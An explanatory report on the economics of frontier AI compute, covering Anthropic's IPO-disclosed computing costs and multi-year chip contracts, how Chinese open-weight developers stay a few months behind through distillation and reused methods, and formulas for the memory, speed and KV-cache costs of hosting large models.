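When a developer rents computing power, another company buys the chips, finds a building and arranges the electricity, and the developer pays as the capacity comes into service. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

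Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same six months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the accounts to estimate where the money went.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
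| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. The last two rows are estimates, because Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them. The last row also includes Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, such as writing code, so it overstates the cost of training and research. Even so, its $5.93 billion for six months is about 40 times what the Chinese developer MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

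Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's computing bill rose 77% from the previous quarter in the third quarter, to $9.86 billion, while revenue rose 47%, to $16.96 billion. At $2 per H100e-hour, $9.86 billion would rent about 2.2 million H100e around the clock for the quarter, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. The real number could be much lower, because some of the money went to other infrastructure and some of the capacity cost more than $2 per H100e-hour.

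Anthropic normally buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and buys short-term capacity when customers want more than it has. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reported that Anthropic secured $5 billion of short-term computing, describing it as "significantly more expensive" than capacity under multi-year agreements. Anthropic gave this as the main reason its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. It would still have made a profit without $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations.

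Anthropic's computing costs fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58% in the third, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic expects to use more short-term computing soon, so that share could rise again.

### Contracts that run for years

By November 10, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace. Roughly half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and the rest runs as late as 2045. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's non-cancellable computing commitments were $54.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence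 on Big Tech partners* (2026).

The largest named deals are below. Their terms are from Tom's Hardware, except the Google minimum, which is from Sean's account of the first November amendment.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased Google TPU systems | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting in stages from 2026 | Only after a default |
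| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
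| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | If Nscale misses delivery or reliability targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | If Lambda misses deadlines |
| AMD | AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaks the contract |

The Google and Amazon contracts require Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than a set minimum. Sean calculated that the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts' terms. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year.

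The $900 billion headline figure includes money that Anthropic may never spend. About $213.8 billion of the total in the first November amendment was subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of additional TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

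The newer suppliers look least certain. In a November 19 note, analyst Nick Patience wrote that Anthropic could now end $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract because Lambda had missed a deadline to secure a data center lease. He added that the Nscale deal depends on financing Nscale hasn't yet found.

The Lambda deal also shows that a developer can depend on several companies for its computing power. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal* reported that Hut 8, a bitcoin mining company, is building the data center in Texas, Nvidia holds the lease, and Lambda sells the computing power to Anthropic. Nvidia also sells Lambda the chips and owns part of the company.

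### Owners that rent to their rivals

SpaceXAI has enough computing power to train large models but rents much of it to a competitor. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100e, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Epoch AI put the price at up to $15 billion a year and suggested that Anthropic might be paying well above the market rate.

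The companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic now expects SpaceXAI to finish delivering the capacity in December 2026, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month after that, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At October's H100 price of $2.74 an hour, that is enough to rent about 1.5 million H100s, two and a half times as many as Epoch AI thinks SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. So SpaceXAI must be charging a high price, adding chips very quickly, or both. In May it was planning to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX.

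Either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. SpaceXAI could take its chips back for its own training, leaving Anthropic three months to replace a large part of its fleet.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic while building or selling models that compete with it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and that both have promised more. Google has a leading laboratory. Amazon has released models called Nova and Microsoft has released models called MAI, but neither company is on Epoch AI's list of the five largest users.

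That may be partly because information is missing. Epoch AI says it doesn't know much about how much frontier work Microsoft and Amazon do themselves, and that they could have a lot of computing power for it, given their size. Both certainly own enough chips to train a leading model. But they have less reason than Google to keep most of their chips for a laboratory of their own, because they earn money from renting them out and from selling OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and Amazon also gains if Anthropic's shares rise.

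Oracle, which rents chips to OpenAI, isn't on the list either. The leading Chinese developers have much smaller fleets and aren't on it, though their models score close to the best.

### Why the group stays small

A developer has to commit to paying for computing long before it knows how many customers it will have. Nscale's capacity for Anthropic won't start to arrive until the end of 2027, and the contract lasts six years, according to ITPro's *Reports*. If Anthropic orders too little, it has to turn customers away or buy expensive short-term capacity, but it still has to pay for everything it orders if demand falls short. Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt the company.

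A new developer faces the same choice without the revenue, so suppliers have to rely on its savings or its investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, which helps convince suppliers that it will still be paying in 2033. Its stock market listing in November raised about $81 billion more.

Even well-funded developers can struggle to get computing capacity quickly. In October, *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (RTTNews, 2026) cited reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. One response has been to use several kinds of chip. *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote software that spreads work across Amazon's, Google's,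 Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. A small developer would find it harder to spare the engineers for this.

Anthropic is also starting to rent data centers and chips more directly, with partners providing the land, power and day-to-day operation. Sites are hard to find. Land is easy to buy, but securing a large power connection, permits and a construction crew can take years. Anthropic's first big program of this kind uses five sites from several developers, totalling 1.43 gigawatts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes another, a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky that TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic's chip leases last only five years, so it may have to fill some of these buildings with new chips several times.

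Power is a much smaller obstacle for a developer that only wants to train one model. A run on 32,000 H100s draws about 46 megawatts before cooling, and a research fleet of 80,000 draws about 116. Gigawatt sites matter to companies that want to serve hundreds of millions of people or train several large models at once.

Skilled staff are also scarce, and they tend to join organisations with plenty of chips. When Meta hired heavily for its new laboratory in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Meta also spent about $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so its computing bill for that quarter was nearly $1.9 million per employee.

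### The other half of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers still used less than half of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Its middle estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. If installation was slower and only 12 million were running, the share would be about half, though Epoch AI's figures for Google and Meta would also be lower.

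The remainder is also used to choose which posts and advertisements to show, run open-weight models, generate images and video, and train models at smaller companies. A research fleet of 80,000 H100s would be 0.5% of the 16 million. The world therefore has plenty of chips for more developers to train models with 10²⁶ operations, but a newcomer needs a large block of linked chips and has to outbid its current users.

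The share outside the leading group may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI calculated that if they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the world total each year, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Real growth is unlikely to be that steady, and Epoch AI expects the leaders to slow down as they run out of chips to take over from others.

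Epoch AI also argues, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), that money is unlikely to be the first thing to limit the leaders. It looks at the $50 billion building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

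Most of that debt pays for TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The $4.5 billion would also be repaid last, so Broadcom's support explains only part of the difference in rates. Google similarly supports the data center loans by promising to cover some of the rent if Fluidstack, which leases the buildings for Anthropic, fails to pay.

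The case is good evidence that a developer like Anthropic can borrow enough. In October, Broadcom announced a second deal of the same kind, worth $63 billion. But Anthropic was already one of the most successful AI companies in the world, and Broadcom and Google supported the loans because they profit from each TPU Anthropic uses. The lenders are also relying on future growth. Understanding AI (2026) calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for its commitments to pay off.

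By November, smaller companies were finding it harder to borrow. Patience reported that Nvidia had promised to be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds, and would help only those that already had financing and working capacity. The unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, were yielding about 15%, compared with 8.5% on the riskiest part of Anthropic's TPU debt. A new developer without a chipmaker's backing would probably pay closer to CoreWeave's rate.

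## How developers with less computing power stay close behind

The leading Chinese developers can stay within a few months of the best American models partly because following costs less than leading. A developer that trains a model six months after its competitors already knows which of their ideas worked and can use their models to produce training data.

### What a follower doesn't have to pay for

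Most research computing goes to experiments, so developers that follow the leaders could save a lot of computing by skipping the experiments that failed. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, other developers learned that large amounts of reinforcement learning were worth trying. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*.

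If followers save this way, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research budgets. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's share fits this theory but Z.ai's doesn't, and called the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax's higher share also comes mostly from its video models, so company accounts offer little support for the theory so far.

The evidence that followers reuse published methods is stronger, because the designs are public and anyone can compare them. CzechCrunch's *Závod o AI nabírá nečekaný směr* describes how DeepSeek published a report on training a 671-billion-parameter model. Moonshot AI tried to enlarge that design to a trillion parameters, ran into technical problems, and published its fixes. Z.ai later added its own training system. For Kimi K3, Moonshot changed how information passes between the model's layers and along a long text. The company says these changes make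 Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning extra computing into capability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*.

Better algorithms help all developers, but they help followers more because followers aim for a level that someone else has already reached. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number.

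| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using an estimated one-eleventh of the compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, which would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.3 over that period. That leaves a factor of about five unexplained. Part of it may be estimation error, since Epoch AI marks its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and part probably comes from distillation or from tuning the model for the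 tests. By the time Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, the best closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 154.

Newer chips save little at 2026 rents, and US export rules have limited which ones Chinese developers can buy.

Followers also get several releases out of one pretraining run. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Z.ai wrote that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Moonshot likewise built Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, by training Kimi K3 further with large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and replacing some of its attention layers, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

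### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large set of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to predict the answers token by token. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Training on a stronger model's answers can require little text. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens, which would cost $125,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,000 times as many. Each answer is valuable because it shows a finished solution, which a weaker model might find only after many failed attempts.

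Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer has distilled a competitor's model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been working together to stop the practice, according to Bloomberg's *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't answer Bloomberg's requests for comment. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi concluded that Moonshot had distilled Claude, probably Fable, but that this was "clearly nothing close to the whole story". Kimi K3 was also the largest open model so far, which explains many of its gains. Its preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models, and a sudden benefit from copying Fable should have put it above that trend.

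### What DeepSeek and Moonshot have disclosed

The best-known cost figure for a Chinese model, $5.576 million, is two years old. DeepSeek calculated it in its December 2024 technical report for V3 by multiplying 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported hours, the chips must have run at about a third of their peak speed. That is near the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, so the figure is believable for that run.

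DeepSeek said its cost figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries, and it used a rental price for the chips instead of what DeepSeek had paid for them. If V3's final run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (about 10% to 23%), DeepSeek's total research computing for V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million.

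DeepSeek's V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, according to Shrivastava's *What is Kimi K3, an open AI model challenging OpenAI and Anthropic*. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files, and found no public evidence of which chips were used to train at least 40% of them. They write that DeepSeek trained V3 entirely on Nvidia chips. According to press reports, DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips and serves it on Huawei's Ascend 950, but the company's model cards and technical reports don't disclose any training on Huawei chips.

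Moonshot has published Kimi K3's design in detail, which allows a rough estimate of its training cost. With 104 billion active parameters, pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as V3, would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations and cost around $36 million on H100s at October 2026 rents and 40% utilisation. The 30 trillion figure is a guess, and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and earlier experiments.

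### Who pays for open-weight models

These budgets are small beside those of American leaders but very large beside the followers' own revenue. Z.ai had $27 million in revenue in the first half of 2025 and spent $312 million, of which $183 million, nearly seven times its revenue, went to research computing. MiniMax had $53 million in revenue in the first nine months of that year and spent $314 million. Epoch AI took these figures from stock market filings. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, slightly less than its revenue.

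Revenue is growing quickly from this low base. Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) reported 2025 revenue of $104.8 million, up 132%, and MiniMax reported $79 million, up 159%, according to The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say* (2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

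| Developer | Recent large model | Parameters | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | About 1.6 trillion | Sought $7.4 billion from investors in August 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Planned a Hong Kong listing in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 series | About 744 billion | Listed in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | Model announced by July 2026 | About 2.7 trillion | Listed in Hong Kong |
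| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Meituan | LongCat 2.0 | About 1.6 trillion | Food delivery |

Companies that give their models away usually earn money from something else. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, as summarized in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, Alibaba and Google use models to bring customers to their clouds, and Nvidia uses its Nemotron models to sell chips. The Chinese government also supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through funds, including one of about $8 billion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that DeepSeek's fundraising would value it at $74 billion. RedMonk considers independent open-weight start-ups to be in a harder position than OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own finances are uncertain.

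Outside China, few developers release models of comparable strength. RedMonk names Nvidia's Nemotron and the American start-up Thinking Machines' Inkling as rare exceptions. The French company Mistral, which reportedly trains on Nvidia chips through CoreWeave, had no model as good as the top Chinese ones when Understanding AI surveyed the field in December 2025. Meta led the open-weight developers until DeepSeek released R1, but it kept the weights of its newer Muse Spark model private.

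### How far behind they are

Analysts usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. They find the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model and count the days between the two. The result depends on which tests they use and when they make the comparison.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated Epoch AI's four-month figure by comparing the best open and closed models on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The gap averaged 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had measured in October 2025.

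HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarizes a comparison that the engineer Sebastian Raschka published in December 2026. He scored every model on the first version of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, because later changes to the tests would distort comparisons across years. He measured each model's lag on the day its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, and Amazon's Ergo 175.

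By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a better open model. It scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Open models' lag therefore looks smallest when measured on release day, while Edwards and Emberson's daily average also includes the days between releases.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

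The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks on computer networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

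In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's own cyber index (*Open-weight models*). AISI's comparison was too early to capture most of the effect of two large jumps by closed models in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result couldn't predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

### Why the measured lag may be wrong

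Benchmarks can make a follower look closer than it is, because developers know the public tests and can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public data but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and his best guess was six, partly because Moonshot ran the tests at maximum effort, which takes many more tokens than rival models typically used. Comparisons of released models also leave out the stronger ones that closed developers keep for internal use.

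The gap can be wider on harder, less familiar work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists, alongside its tax benchmark, a software engineering test in which models had to choose designs and spot hidden risks in systems they hadn't seen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder both scored 16.1%, so the test mostly separates Anthropic and OpenAI from everyone else, including companies with huge numbers of chips.

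Testing can also make open models look worse than they are. Many evaluators reach them through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured server lowers the score. Ríos and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which the model GLM-4.6 scored from roughly 0% to 85% on a set of hard science questions, depending on the hosting company. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to tune its setup for them.

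Mozilla's four-month figure is the lag for the best open models, most of which need large servers. The lag is longer for models that fit on one server or one graphics card. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one graphics card scored 40.

### Whether a follower can take the lead

Chinese models already beat some American ones at some tasks. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* judged in July that GLM-5.2 was better at tasks such as creating software than anything Google then offered. In Moonshot's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on a test of very long programming tasks and scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4.

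Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Open models start 4.4 months behind and would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held. Epoch AI measured a slight widening of the gap, which makes that doubtful, and small changes in either rate would move the date by years.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects open-model developers to keep chasing closed ones. In *What comes next with open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he estimated that open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind, and called the stable gap remarkable given their developers' far smaller budgets. In a 2026 Interconnects post, *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he suggested that closed developers could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. A company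 that releases weights sees little of how people use the copies. Lambert thinks the long-term result depends more on economics than on ability.

His argument fits how followers save money. As a developer approaches the frontier, it has fewer published methods to copy and fewer stronger models to distill, and it has to start paying for its own failed experiments. China's leading firms would have to pay for those experiments on about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. They could still take the lead with a better idea, or with money from investors, a parent company or the state.

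### How much chip controls hold them back

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, the chip that DeepSeek used for V3, to comply with the first version of the rules.

Meituan has trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. The analyst Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022". Z.ai has also disclosed training on Huawei chips, and Alibaba reportedly uses its own T-Head chips alongside Nvidia's.

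Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips. Epoch AI read 1,604 job advertisements from six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and concluded that they still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. Ríos and colleagues found that American chips are improving faster than Chinese ones, and they cite reports of Chinese companies obtaining restricted chips illegally. Companies would have no reason to take that risk if domestic chips were as good.

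Export controls on chips probably limit experiments and customer service more than final training runs. A run of 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations would need about 6,000 H100s for 90 days, which a large company can assemble even with restricted supplies. Running experiments and serving customers require many more. Moonshot ran out of capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3, according to CzechCrunch. thezvi argues that selling Chinese developers more chips would help them both run their current models and build better ones.

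### Limits on distillation, and weights that stay private

In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models. According to @IT, it also hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Google and OpenAI joined a day late.

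The legal basis for stopping distillation is weak. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, so the American developers complain that distillers have broken their terms of service. They can close accounts, but a distiller can open new ones or buy access through a reseller. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb measured a lag of nearly ten months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. If thezvi is right that distillation only partly explains how developers with less computing power stay close behind, a fully effective ban would lengthen the lag, but not back to ten months. Nobody has published a test that isolates the effect of distillation.

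Developers can widen the gap between open and closed models by withholding their weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025 and launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights. RedMonk found that, overall, developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and that the reasons for the delay have shifted from safety reviews to commercial ones. Moonshot is an exception. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks after launching the model.

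Withholding weights wouldn't make Chinese developers less capable, since Alibaba can sell access to Qwen4-Max as OpenAI does with its models. People who want to host a model themselves would fall further behind, as would smaller developers that build on other companies' releases.

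## How memory, speed and batching set the cost of hosting

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model has to work out what hardware can run it, how fast it will run and what each response will cost. A few formulas answer most of these questions. The examples below use an invented model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, and 4-bit weights. Its proportions are similar to those of real models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has roughly 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

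### Loading the weights

Before it can answer anything, the server copies the weights from disk into the fast memory beside its processors.

weight memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

At half a byte per weight, the invented model takes 500 gigabytes (GB). Loading it from a disk that reads 10 GB per second takes 50 seconds. Hosts therefore keep a model loaded between requests, and they pay for the memory even when no one is using the model.

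### Reading the prompt

When a request arrives, the server runs the whole prompt through the model, a step that engineers call prefill. It already knows every token of the prompt, so it can process thousands of them at once and use each weight it fetches many times. The speed depends mainly on arithmetic:

reading time = 2 × active parameters × prompt tokens ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

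The invented model needs 64 billion operations per token, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵ for a 100,000-token prompt. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed would take 1.6 seconds to process it, and a home computer with a hundredth of their arithmetic speed would take nearly three minutes. Very long prompts take longer than the formula gives, because it leaves out the work of relating the tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the prompt.

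Half of peak speed is a reasonable guess for reading prompts. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) modelled the cost of serving several models on H100s and expected utilisation of 50% or more at this step. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, he calculated about 17% utilisation while generating answers. On those figures, a host should charge about three times as much for an output token as for an input token.

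### Generating the answer

The server then writes the answer one token at a time, a step called decode. With a single user, the processor has to fetch all the active weights from memory for each token and uses each weight only once. The arithmetic takes so little time that the processor mostly waits for memory.

The speed limit therefore comes from memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second:

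tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The invented model reads 32 billion half-byte weights, or 16 GB, for each token. A machine with 500 GB per second of memory bandwidth can therefore produce at most about 31 tokens, or about 23 words, a second, which is faster than most people read. If every token used all trillion weights, the same machine would produce at most one token a second.

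Mixture-of-experts models suit people who run a model for their own use. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites a server costing about $10,000 that runs the full 671-billion-parameter model at nearly 20 tokens a second.

When a host spreads a model over several chips, their combined memory bandwidth limits how fast it can generate tokens, but real servers fall far short of that limit. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) gives the example of Z.ai's GLM-5 on eight B200 chips. At 4-bit precision, the model reads about 21 GB per token, and the chips can together read 64,000 GB per second, so the limit is about 3,047 tokens a second, or a third of a millisecond per token. Ordinary serving software launches thousands of small programs on the chips one after another, and starting and coordinating them takes much longer than that.

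TileRT, which keeps a single program running on the chips instead, reached 494 tokens a second on such a server with short prompts. That is about a third of the bandwidth limit, which was roughly 1,500 tokens a second with the 8-bit weights it used. Adding more chips eventually slows generation, because they spend more time exchanging results than they save on reading memory. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3 reaches its top speed for one user on 14 H100s. The bandwidth formula is therefore more accurate for a slow machine with one or two chips than for a fast server.

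### The KV cache

To choose the next token, a model compares the current token with the earlier ones in the conversation. The server saves two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes, and each conversation needs its own.

KV cache memory = bytes per token × tokens per conversation × number of conversations

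bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A head is a part of the network that makes one kind of comparison between tokens. The server saves both a key and a value for each head, which accounts for the factor of 2. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that comes to 516,096 bytes per token, which matches the figure from Zhao and colleagues.

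The table uses their figures for three models. The last column assumes a server with 1.8 terabytes of memory left for conversations, about what eight B300 chips would have after loading the invented model.

| Model | KV cache per token | 100,000-token conversation | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 kilobytes | 7 GB | About 255 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 kilobytes | 33 GB | About 55 |
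| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 kilobytes | 52 GB | About 35 |

DeepSeek-V3 needs much less memory than the others because it saves a compressed version of the keys and values, but this requires more arithmetic. Erdil calculates that the comparisons take four times as many operations as in a standard design.

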